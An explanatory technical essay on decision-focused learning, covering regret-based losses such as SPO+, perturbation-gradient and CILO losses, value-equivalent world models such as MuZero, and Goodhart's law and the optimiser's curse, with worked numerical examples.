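Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, give a small example. Someone can take one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The boundary between the two cones is the line where the predicted values are equal. The first four rows below are predictions from the survey, and the last row multiplies the true values by ten.

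| Predicted values | Squared error | Item taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | second | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 |
| 25 and 30 | 1,235.25 | second | 0 |

The last row has no regret because the SPO loss does not depend on the scale of the prediction. If a plan is optimal under ĉ, it is also optimal under αĉ for any α > 0, so w(αĉ) = w(ĉ) and the loss is the same. Training only on regret therefore does not penalize predictions in the wrong units.

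Liu notes that making an error larger without changing its direction never lowers the regret. So a better prediction can lead to a worse decision only when the two predictions' errors point in different directions, as in the second and third rows.

Liu also suggests collecting data near the point where the best choice changes. In a route problem where that point is near x = 1, observations between 0 and 2 are much more useful than observations above 4, where the choice is already clear.

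The same geometry explains why gradient descent, the usual training method, can't use regret as its loss. Gradient descent moves the parameters step by step down the slope of the loss. Inside a cone, a slight change in ĉ doesn't change the plan, so the regret stays the same and its gradient is zero. On a wall, the regret jumps and has no gradient.

Adding up many training examples does not fix this. In Hu and colleagues' example with the switching point θ, the average regret over all possible cases has a useful slope, but the regret on each data point has a slope of zero, so the sum over the data points does too.

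Minimising regret is also hard without gradients. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that with two options and equal stakes, the SPO loss is the ordinary error rate of a classifier. Minimising that error rate can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, so minimising regret is at least as hard. Practical methods therefore change the problem slightly, by smoothing the solver or replacing the loss.

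### Smoothing the solver

By the chain rule, the training gradient is the product of three slopes: regret with respect to the plan, the plan with respect to the predicted costs, and the predicted costs with respect to the parameters. The second slope causes difficulty, but only in some problems. If the objective is curved, the best plan can shift gradually as the prediction changes. Donti, Amos and Kolter trained models on such problems in 2017.

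They did not need a formula for the best plan, because its slope follows from the conditions that it satisfies. Suppose that w is a single number that minimises g(ĉ, w). The slope of g in w is zero at the best plan, and it has to stay zero as ĉ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

dw/dĉ = −(∂²g/∂ĉ∂w) / (∂²g/∂w²)

With many variables and constraints, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve.

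Linear costs have no curvature, so Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe added some. As Mandi and colleagues describe the method, training uses a plan that minimises

ĉ · w + μ‖w‖²

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. This is the allowed plan closest to the point −ĉ/(2μ), and it moves continuously as ĉ moves. For a choice between two routes, let w be the share of traffic that takes route B, and let d be the predicted extra cost of B. The smoothed plan is

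w = ½ − d/(4μ), kept between 0 and 1

The real solver moves all the traffic from B to A at d = 0. The smoothed solver moves it gradually as d rises from −2μ to 2μ, so the plan has a slope of −1/(4μ) in that range. Training scores the smoothed plan on the true costs, and the extra term is dropped when the model is deployed.

Choosing μ is a compromise. If μ is large, the model trains for a plan nobody will use, one that splits traffic between the routes. If μ is small, the band is narrow, so most training examples fall outside it and again have zero slope. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a log barrier, which grows without limit as a plan approaches any constraint. The plan then always stays inside the feasible set and always has a slope, but more smoothing still moves it further from the plan the solver would choose.

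### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas keep the solver unchanged and replace the SPO loss with a convex one. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They derive the new loss by taking successively looser upper bounds on the SPO loss until they reach a convex one.

Let V(c) be the cost of the cheapest plan when the costs are c. V is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, the opposite of convex. The chosen plan w(ĉ) has predicted cost V(ĉ), so adding and subtracting α times that amount changes nothing:

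regret = (c − αĉ) · w(ĉ) + αV(ĉ) − V(c)

1. Replace w(ĉ) in the first term with whichever allowed plan makes that term largest. This can only raise the total, which becomes αV(ĉ) − V(αĉ − c) − V(c). A larger α gives a tighter bound. When the feasible set has finitely many corners, a large enough α gives the regret exactly, because the predicted costs then dominate the comparison.
2. Set α = 2 for every example. Elmachtoub and Grigas justify using one value for all examples by pointing out that α only rescales the predictions, which the model can do for itself.
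3. The term 2V(ĉ) is still concave. Replace V(ĉ), the predicted cost of the plan that looks cheapest, with ĉ · w(c), the predicted cost of the plan that really is cheapest. This is never smaller, and it is linear in ĉ.

The result is

SPO+ loss = 2ĉ · w(c) − V(2ĉ − c) − V(c)

which is the same as

SPO+ loss = (2ĉ − c) · w(c) − V(2ĉ − c)

In the second form, the vector 2ĉ − c is the prediction with its error doubled. If a road really costs 10 and the model predicts 12, the entry is 14. SPO+ is the regret that the truly best plan would have under these costs, so it is zero when that plan would still be the best.

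In the two-item example, the second item is really worth 0.5 more than the first. If the model predicts that it is worth g more, then

SPO+ loss = max(0, 0.5 − 2g)

The loss is zero when the predicted gap is at least half the true one. Predictions of 2.9 and 3 are nearly exact and lead to the right choice, but they have a loss of 0.3 because the gap between them is too small. Predictions of 2.5 and 2 have a loss of 1.5, three times their regret of 0.5, and the loss keeps growing as the predictions get worse, while the regret stays the same. Apart from scaling, this is the hinge loss, which support vector machines have long used in place of the error rate.

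One training step on a routing problem lowers the predicted cost of roads on the truly best route and raises it for roads on the route that looks best under 2ĉ − c, where ĉ is the predicted cost and c is the true cost. Predictions for roads on both routes or neither do not change. Each step takes one solver call per example. If the model and the constraints are linear, the training problem is a single linear programme.

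SPO+ remains a common choice: *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) adopts it because the SPO loss itself is too hard to minimise.

### A theorem for the wrong case

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the expected SPO+ loss also minimises expected regret, provided that:

- the model can be any function of x;
- the costs, given x, have a density that is positive everywhere and symmetric about their mean;
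- exactly one plan is best for the mean costs, and there is more than one allowed plan.

At the minimum of the expected loss, the average gradient is zero, so the average of w(c) must equal the average of w(2ĉ − c). If ĉ is the mean cost vector, then 2ĉ − c is the reflection of c through the mean. Because the distribution of c is symmetric about its mean, 2ĉ − c has the same distribution as c, and the two averages are equal. The rest of the proof shows that no other prediction achieves the minimum.

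If the cost distribution is symmetric but has no density, minimising the SPO+ loss can still lead to the wrong decision. In one counterexample, a decision-maker can do nothing at no cost, take option 1 or take option 2. The costs of the two options are equally likely to be (−2, 1) or (0, −1). On average, option 1 saves 1 and option 2 saves nothing. Predicting costs of −0.25 and −0.5 minimises the SPO+ loss but leads the decision-maker to choose option 2.

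*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) turns the theorem into numerical bounds on the regret that remains when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. According to Gupta and Huang, these bounds imply that regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for model classes that have ordinary complexity and contain the true average costs.

The theorem shows that SPO+ leads to the mean costs when the model class contains them. Least squares does too, and Hu and colleagues showed that its regret usually falls faster. But people use SPO+ because they expect the class not to contain the mean costs, and the theorem does not cover that case. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge that theory cannot establish in advance which of the two losses is better, and that the argument for SPO+ has to rest on experiments.

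Gupta and Huang trace the problem to the third step of the derivation, which is a good approximation only if the prediction is close to the cost that actually occurs. A limited model cannot be close everywhere. In their simplest simulation, someone must decide whether to take an action whose average cost is 2 − 4x for x up to 0.55 and −0.2 after that, with x spread evenly from 0 to 2. The right policy is to act when x is above 0.5. The least-squares line crosses zero at about 1.14, so using it to decide means not acting between 0.5 and 1.14, which loses around 42% of the available saving even with unlimited data.

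If the observed costs had no noise, SPO+ would solve this problem, because the line 1 − 2x crosses zero at the right point and has an SPO+ loss of zero. But Gupta and Huang add skewed noise, which gives about a quarter of the observed costs on the flat stretch the wrong sign, and no line can be close to those costs. In their simulations, as the bend in the cost curve became sharper, regret rose almost as quickly with SPO+ as with least squares.

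SPO+ can also fail under misspecification without noise if there are more than two options. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, give an example in which three options cost 1, 2 and 2, and the model can predict only (10, 1.1, 1) or (1, 3, 100). Squared error favours the first prediction, which leads to a wrong choice. They state that SPO+ favours it too, but this is a mistake, because the formula gives a loss of 19 for the first prediction and 0 for the second.

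Their point does hold with different numbers. Suppose the true costs of three options are 1, 2 and 10, and the model can predict either (1, 5, 1.1) or (1.1, 1, 5). The first prediction leads to the best option, while the second leads to the option that costs 2, for a regret of 1. The SPO+ losses are 8.8 and 1.2, so minimizing SPO+ favors the second prediction. The first has a high loss because it puts the third option at 1.1, close to the best option's 1, even though the solver would not choose the third option.

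SPO+ can still be useful when the model is misspecified. In that setting, it often outperforms least squares in experiments. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that a variant that allows for errors in the predicted costs made better decisions than SPO+ on nonlinear problems, despite predicting less accurately. The theorem does not explain these results.

### Perturbation-gradient losses

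Gupta and Huang designed their losses for the misspecified case. Suppose the model predicts ĉ and the true costs are c. Add a tiny multiple of the true costs to the prediction, giving ĉ + λc. If the change is too small to alter the plan, the lowest predicted cost rises by λ times c · w(ĉ). Therefore

slope of V at ĉ in the direction c = c · w(ĉ)

The right-hand side is the true cost of the chosen plan, which is the quantity that training should lower. It jumps at the walls between cones, but it is the slope of V, which has no jumps. Gupta and Huang estimate the slope from two nearby values of V. Their backward version is

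PG loss = [V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc)] / h

for a small step h. There is also a central version, which uses a step in each direction and did better in their simplest experiment. A forward version matches an older method, apart from the size of the step, but it underestimates the cost of the chosen plan, which makes bad predictions look better than they are.

This loss is closely related to SPO+. With α = 1/h, the backward loss equals the bound from the first step of Elmachtoub and Grigas's derivation, apart from the constant V(c). SPO+ fixes α at 2 and then makes the result convex. Gupta and Huang don't make it convex, and they let α grow as the data accumulate.

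In the example with costs of 1, 2 and 10, a step of h = 0.1 is too large because it gives a loss of 9 for the right prediction and 2 for the wrong one. With h = 0.01, the losses are 1 and 2, which equal the true costs of the two choices.

The gradient of the backward loss is [w(ĉ) − w(ĉ − hc)]/h. It is zero unless the step from ĉ to ĉ − hc changes the optimal plan, so only examples near a change of plan affect training. Unlike the gradients of regret itself, these gradients average to the gradient of the expected loss, so ordinary gradient descent can use them.

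Gupta and Huang prove that the model with the lowest backward loss on the training data approaches the lowest regret in its class as the data grow, even if the class does not contain the true model. If the feasible set has finitely many corners and h shrinks as 1/√n, the remaining gap in regret shrinks at the same rate. They describe this as the first such result for a loss that gradient methods can minimise. They assume that the model's predictions are spread out smoothly, because otherwise many of them could lie exactly on a wall.

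The theorem concerns the global minimum of the training loss, but the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may not find it. Finding it is NP-hard in the worst case. A smaller h brings the loss closer to regret but also makes the slopes steeper near the walls and leaves more of the surface flat. In their experiments, Gupta and Huang started each run from the SPO+ solution and chose h by testing several values on 200 held-out examples. The good results therefore come partly from SPO+, which supplied the starting points.

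### Aiming at a target cost

Bennouna and colleagues wanted a loss whose minimum gradient descent could reliably find. They start from a target β for the average true cost. A decision rule assigns a plan to each x, and their CILO loss compares two averages of predicted cost:

CILO loss = (lowest predicted cost of any rule whose true cost is at most β) − (lowest predicted cost of any rule)

The loss cannot be negative, because the first search covers fewer rules. It is zero when the rule chosen using the predictions meets the target. If the target β is the lowest true cost that any model in the class can achieve, the models with zero loss are exactly those with the lowest regret, even under misspecification. In the three-option example with β = 1, only the first option meets the target, so the CILO loss is 1 − 1 = 0 for the right prediction and 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 for the wrong one.

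For models that are linear in their parameters, the loss also has no poor local minima. Scaling all the parameters by any positive factor scales the predicted costs, and therefore the loss, by the same factor. The slope of the loss in that direction is thus proportional to the loss itself. Where the slope is zero in every direction, the loss must be zero, which is its minimum.

This brings back the loophole in the SPO loss, where setting every parameter to zero ties all the plans and also gives a loss of zero. Bennouna and colleagues smooth the loss and give a procedure that moves the parameters away from zero when training pushes them toward it. Their guarantee also assumes that exact ties have probability zero and that near-ties are rare for every model in the class. The hardness result for arbitrary data still holds.

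Nobody knows the right β in advance, so the method requires a search for it. In their experiments, the researchers trained a model for each of 96 values, from the cost of a perfect plan up to the cost that SPO+ achieved. Gupta and Huang's method needs one training run for each value of h, while SPO+ needs no such search.

Bennouna and colleagues also define misspecification differently, counting a class as misspecified only if even its best member has regret. By that definition the straight lines in the two-route problem are well specified, since 3x − 2 always leads to the right route. Their bound on the error from limited data weakens as the best member's regret approaches zero. Restoring the bound requires setting β above the lowest achievable cost, but the method is then only guaranteed to reach a cost near β. Its guarantee is therefore strongest when every available model has substantial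 regret. They tested the method only on synthetic data with 20 training examples, and they suspect that it overfits when the class is rich.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to decision training is computing time. It usually calls the solver for every example on every pass through the data, while least squares never calls it during training. Mandi and colleagues note that even convex planning problems typically take orders of magnitude more computation than a layer of a neural network, and problems with whole-number decisions can be far slower.

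Liu lists several ways to reduce computing time. One is to train a neural network to imitate the solver, and another is to learn an approximation of the regret and train the predictor on that. A third skips the cost prediction and learns plans directly. The savings can be large, but each method adds another approximation between the training loss and the true cost. If the imitation solver is wrong about a plan, the predictor will be trained on that error.

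Critics also object that the losses with guarantees under misspecification are not convex. Gupta and Huang reply that convexity often makes no difference in practice, because training a neural network with hidden layers is a non-convex problem even when the loss is convex. This is a good answer for neural networks but a weaker one for linear models, which are the most likely to be misspecified. With a linear model, SPO+ can be minimised reliably, but the minimum may still be the wrong model, as the three-option example shows. The user therefore has to choose between minimising the wrong loss reliably and minimising a better one without a guarantee of finding its minimum.

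The objection about reuse is harder to answer. When a road closes or the goal changes, the boundaries between predictions that lead to different plans move, so errors that used to be harmless can change the plan. As a partial remedy, Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest training on a weighted average of regret and squared error.

In the two-route problem, for example, the line 4x − 3.01 always leads to the right route. Its predictions also stay close to the data, with an average squared error of just over 3.8, compared with 2.8 for the least-squares line and 8.8 for 3x − 2. Its weighted average of squared error and regret is lower than the least-squares line's once the weight on regret is a little more than five times the weight on squared error. But no theorem determines the right weight, which depends on the units of cost and on how much the user cares about other tasks.

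Finally, decision training requires the true objective and the constraints at training time. The methods above assume the constraints are known. Mandi and colleagues explain that if the model had to predict them too, it could produce plans that turn out to be impossible, and regret would no longer be well defined unless the decision-maker could repair those plans.

These methods also need the full cost vector for each past case, including the costs of plans nobody tried. A city that has travel times only for the roads its drivers took can still fit a model to each of those roads by least squares, but it cannot calculate the regret of a route if some of that route's times are missing.

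Researchers have relaxed parts of this requirement. Bennouna and colleagues describe a method by Sun, Liu and Li that learns from past optimal plans without needing past costs, but its guarantee holds only if the model class contains a model with no regret. Capitaine and colleagues let both the data and the costs change over time, and the decision-maker learns the costs only after acting, then updates the model before the next round. They prove that the average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks over the rounds, without assuming that the class contains the true model. However, one step of their algorithm needs a nearly exact solution to a non-convex problem. They also assume that the decision-maker sees the whole cost vector after each round, whereas a driver usually learns only how long the chosen route took.

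## The case for modelling only what planning uses

In chess or robotics, each decision changes the situation the agent faces next, so a planner needs a world model to predict where its actions will lead. Engineers usually train world models to predict everything the agent observes, including details that don't affect the plan, such as the clouds behind a road. Reinforcement learning researchers call this form of proxy-loss mismatch "objective mismatch". One proposed remedy is to train the model only on the quantities the planner will calculate from it.

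### States, values and the Bellman operator

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function v_π(s) is the average total reward the agent collects from s onwards by following π. Later rewards count for less in this total because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

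To calculate a value function, planners use the Bellman operator T_π, which turns any guess v about the values into a more accurate one:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

The average is over the actions that π chooses in s and the states they lead to. Applying the operator repeatedly gives v_π, whatever the first guess. The planner uses the model only to calculate these averages, so two models that give the same averages lead to the same plan.

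*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states, here called home, X and Y. The agent earns a reward of 1 every time it arrives home or stays there, and every action in X or Y leads straight home. At home, the agent can choose between actions a and b.

| | Stays home | Goes to X | Goes to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
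| Action a, true probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Action b, true probabilities | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Action a, model fitted by maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action a, model fitted to values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.9, home is worth 7.06 if the agent always chooses a and 6.10 if it always chooses b. Action a is better because it keeps the agent at home more often. The agent goes home from both X and Y, so they always have the same value, and the planner only needs to know how often each action keeps the agent at home.

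Suppose the model is too simple to describe both actions because it has to give staying home and going to Y the same probability. The standard way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable. The fitted model gives the right probability of going to X and splits the rest equally between staying home and going to Y. It describes action b exactly, but it predicts that action a keeps the agent at home only 30% of the time, so the planner chooses b.

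A model fitted to the values gives 50%, the closest it can get to the true 60%, and the planner chooses a. To do this, the model has to assign zero probability to a move from home to X that happens 40% of the time. Its log loss is therefore infinite, but it leads to the best policy.

### Value-aware learning and value equivalence

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to value-aware model learning, a method by Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski. For each observed transition, the method compares the value of the state that the agent reached with the average value of the states that the model predicts:

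loss = [v(s′) − average of v over the model's predictions]²

The agent does not know the true values while it is learning, so the original method minimises the loss for the worst-case value function v in a given family. In a small test problem with a low-resolution model, this method gave more accurate value estimates and led to more reward than maximum likelihood. But the worst case is hard to optimise, and in 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst-case v with the agent's latest estimate of v.

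Grimm and colleagues ask which models such a planner could accept. They define two models as value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators of the two models. The functions can assign any number to each state and need not be the value function of a policy.

Each new policy or function adds equations that an acceptable model has to satisfy. The true model satisfies all of them, so enlarging the sets can only rule out other models. Eventually the true model is the only one left, because the functions will include those that are 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. The average of such a function over the next state is the probability of reaching that state, so a model that matches the true one on all of these functions, for every action, has every transition probability right.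 If the model class does not contain the true model, no model in it will then be acceptable.

In the three-state example, matching the function that is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere fixes how often each action keeps the agent at home. The model can still divide the remaining probability between X and Y in any way, unless it must also match a function that distinguishes them. Adding a weighted sum of earlier functions doesn't constrain the model further, because a model that matches two functions also matches every weighted sum of them.

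With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 20 rows of 10 probabilities, one row for each combination of state and action. Each row has to add up to 1, which leaves 9 free numbers per row and 180 in total. For S states and A actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that matching m independent policies on k independent functions leaves at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

free dimensions. With 2 policies and 3 functions, that is 10 × (20 − 6) = 140. The bound is loose because it ignores the requirement that each row add up to 1. Two policies that behave differently in every state determine the updates for both actions, so each row has to satisfy three equations as well as that requirement. Unless some combination of the three functions is constant, this leaves 6 free numbers per row, or 120 in total. Two-thirds of the model can still be wrong without affecting any of the six updates.

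Maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one. If action a instead keeps the agent at home half the time and leads to X the other half, the restricted class contains a model with exactly the right values. That model gives a 50% chance of staying home and a 50% chance of going to Y. The maximum-likelihood model still matches the frequency of X, but predicts that the agent stays home 25% of the time.

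### Tests with models that are too small

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea in Four Rooms, a maze with 68 states, and Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. They collected a million transitions by acting at random, then trained models that could not represent the environment exactly. Each model assigned the current state to one of a limited number of categories, then predicted the next state from the category alone. They ran every version 30 times and scored each model by the reward its policy earned in the real environment.

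Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood in every reported setting for these two tasks, and the gap was widest for the most restricted models. Value equivalence also did better in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The models in that task were neural networks, and the functions to match were five randomly initialised networks, which the researchers replaced at every training step.

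Some of the tests in Four Rooms and Catch used exact value functions of randomly chosen policies, calculated from the true environment, which a learning agent would not have. Other tests used only the agent's own features, which grouped similar states together, and value equivalence still did better. But all three tasks are small, and the researchers tested maximum likelihood with models they had deliberately restricted.

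Matching on every possible function is also more than planning needs, because most functions are not the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that the model give every policy the right value function. Many inaccurate models can meet this requirement, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. In the three-state example, any model with the right probability of staying home qualifies, however it divides the rest between X and Y. In the Four Rooms maze, one such model wrongly lets the agent move diagonally, but the errors cancel out in the values.

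### MuZero

MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known system that learns this way. It reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, argues against learning a model separately from planning because the agent then cannot adapt the model to make planning work well.

MuZero turns an observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, and predicts how each action changes it. It also predicts the reward, the value and the policy from every hidden state. Training runs the model several steps ahead and compares these predictions with the rewards the agent received, later estimates of the value and the moves a search selected. Nothing in the loss requires a hidden state to describe the board or the screen. *On the role of planning in model-based deep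 reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version that also had to predict observations. That version's model was slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much as before.

In their first paper, Grimm and colleagues read MuZero's loss as an approximate form of value equivalence over several steps. The policies are the action sequences the agent tried, and the functions are parts of its value and policy predictions. They suggest that MuZero may outperform similar earlier systems because it matches many policies and functions, perhaps enough to cover what planning requires. They present this as a conjecture that leaves out many details.

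In their second paper, Grimm and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times a simplified version of MuZero's loss. Lowering the loss therefore limits the error, but only for the policy that collected the data. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to give the right values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. To narrow this gap, they stored past policies with their value functions and added a loss for matching those functions. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

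### One objective for the model and the policy

Value equivalence changes how the model learns, but the policy still has a separate objective. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train both the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return.

Let p be the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions in the real environment, and q its probability in the model. An average over real sequences equals an average over the model's sequences in which each one has weight p/q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so if returns are positive,

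log(average real return) ≥ average in the model of [log(return) + log(p/q)]

The policy can raise the right-hand side by seeking high returns and avoiding moves where the model is inaccurate, and the model can raise it by generating realistic sequences with high returns.

The best model for this objective multiplies the true probability of each sequence by its return and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it favours high returns more than the true model does. Suppose a policy earns 4 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 2.5. With an accurate model, the right-hand side is half of log 4, which guarantees an average return of only 2. With a model that gives the better outcome a probability of 80%, the right-hand side is log 2.5, which matches the true average. Using this optimistic model alone would overestimate the average return as 3.4, but the log(p/q) term corrects for this.

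Because p is unknown, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's and estimate the ratio from its output. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. In a grid with obstacles, they forced the model to treat all the squares in each 3 × 3 block alike, so it could not represent the walls' exact positions. The classifier detected the model's errors near the walls, the reward there fell as a result, and the agent found a way round. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

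On simulated robots, the same term discouraged exploration and made results worse, so they removed it from the policy's objective. The model and the policy then no longer shared an objective, and the lower bound no longer applied. On three locomotion tasks, this version performed about as well as MBPO, a standard method that trains its models by maximum likelihood. It performed better than MBPO on all four manipulation tasks. These results support their way of training the model, but they do not test the joint objective.

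### When the values are wrong

An agent that fits its model to values also has to learn those values, often from the same model. Early in training, the value estimates can be badly wrong, and the model then learns to reproduce their errors.

Grimm and colleagues partly answer this in their second paper. If the agent compares k steps in the model with n steps in the real environment, their bound on the model's error multiplies any error in the agent's value estimate by γ^k + γ^n. With 20 steps of each, this factor is 0.24 when γ = 0.9, but 1.64 when γ = 0.99, the value they used throughout their first paper. With γ = 0.99, the model therefore has to run many more steps before early errors in the value estimate stop mattering.

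Wrong values can also make training unstable. According to Wei and colleagues, Voelcker and co-authors found in 2022 that the value-aware loss could explode when early value estimates were poor. They instead penalised errors in the predicted state, weighted by how steeply the value changes in each direction. With large networks, this new loss performed similarly to maximum likelihood. It did better when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant information.

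In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that training with Farahmand's 2018 loss, which earlier papers had called unstable, was stable when the model predicted hidden states, as MuZero's does. Many recent systems also add an auxiliary loss for predicting the next hidden state, which teaches the model useful transitions before the value estimates are accurate. In the 2025 experiments, training was stable without the auxiliary loss, but the agent achieved almost nothing on simulated humanoid tasks. Successful systems therefore often model more than planning uses, although they predict learned features instead of raw observations.

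Voelcker and colleagues also identified a bias that accurate values do not remove. It affects models that sample the next state at random instead of making a single prediction. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts the better state with probability q. The average squared difference between a sampled prediction and a sampled outcome is

100 × [0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 60 − 20q

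The correct model, with q = 0.6, has a loss of 48. A model that always predicts the better state has a loss of 40, so training favours it even though it predicts an average value of 10 when the true average is 6. The loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, and training can reduce that variance by making the model too certain.

The remedy is to sample several predictions, estimate their variance and subtract it from the loss. In the example, this lowers the correct model's loss to 24 and leaves the other model's at 40. Across 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved agents trained with a MuZero-style loss on the simulated humanoid but made less difference on a simulated dog. MuZero avoids this bias because its model makes a single prediction. Voelcker and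 colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, such a model can give exactly the right average value one step ahead, even in a random environment.

### New goals

Suppose the agent in the three-state example now earns its reward for reaching X instead of home. Action a is still the better choice, because it leads to X 40% of the time, compared with 20% for b. But the model fitted to the old values predicts that a never leads to X, so a planner using it chooses b. The maximum-likelihood model gives the correct probability of reaching X after each action, so a planner using it chooses a. Changing only the reward has reversed which model leads to the better choice.

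*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes reuse as a central advantage of world models, because an agent that has learned how its environment works can plan for a new goal by changing only the reward. Value equivalence can accommodate new goals if the designer knows them in advance and adds their value functions to the set. But each independent value function added leaves less of the environment that the model can ignore, until the agent needs the true model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by starting with an agent that can generalise to new goals and giving an algorithm that recovers a world model from it.

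MuZero's model becomes less accurate even when only the policy changes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a lunar landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The learned models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and their errors grew as a policy moved further from the one that had collected the data. MuZero can still play well because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates highly, where the model is more accurate. This also limits how far planning can improve on the existing policy.

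Some evidence is more encouraging. When Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic models for other tasks in a small grid, the models sped up learning on difficult tasks that resembled the original and did not slow it down on the others. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC, which trains its model to predict values, rewards and its own hidden states, performed almost twice as well on new tasks after training on many others as it did from scratch. But the agent still had to train on each new task, so this falls short of planning for a new goal immediately.

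Training on prediction does not guarantee transfer either. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested a diverse set of world models on goals that required new combinations of states and actions, and the models had difficulty even when the training data covered those states and actions separately. If the data come from an agent pursuing one goal, a model can learn what usually happens under that agent's policy instead of what each action causes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends that anyone who calls a world model accurate specify the policies, value functions and outcomes for which it is accurate.

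## The case that any stand-in fails when optimised hard enough

Engineers can train a model on prediction error, regret or values, but in each case a program then searches for the option that scores best on a measure somebody was able to write down. Sceptics distrust that search, however carefully the engineers trained the model, because a measure can track a goal closely in ordinary cases and still fail in the few cases that a search picks out.

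In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Later writers on accounting and education turned this into the better-known adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neither version explains why the failure happens or how much pressure causes it.

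### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a stand-in can fail when optimised. These partly match the sources of mismatch in the two-route and newsvendor problems.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. The noise often comes from limited data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The same selection effect is why the road that looks best out of ten tends to disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

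In extremal Goodhart, the search moves into a region where the observed relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model class that is too small. A low-degree polynomial can fit well where the higher-order terms are small, but selecting on its predictions leads to points where those terms are large. Another cause is limited data, as with the driver who has seen route B only in light traffic and keeps taking it when traffic is heavy. The relationship itself can also differ between regions, as it does for wind speed, which rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

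Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the measure does not affect the goal. Grades correlate with learning, but a teacher does not teach a pupil anything by raising the pupil's grades. The model predicts the wrong quantity, because the decision depends on what an action causes and the model predicts only which things usually occur together.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In one story, which may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The earlier traffic and demand problems had no agent trying to influence the model.

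### The optimiser's curse

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that n options are all truly worth 0, and that each estimate contains an independent error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but a decision-maker who picks the highest estimate is picking the largest of n errors. All n errors are below v with probability Φ(v)^n, where Φ(v) is the probability that one of them is. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, so its average is

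∫ v × n × Φ(v)^(n−1) × φ(v) dv

where φ is the density of a single error.

| Number of options | Average estimate for the best-looking option | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The average keeps growing with n, but slowly, and never exceeds √(2 log n). *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. They call the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment.

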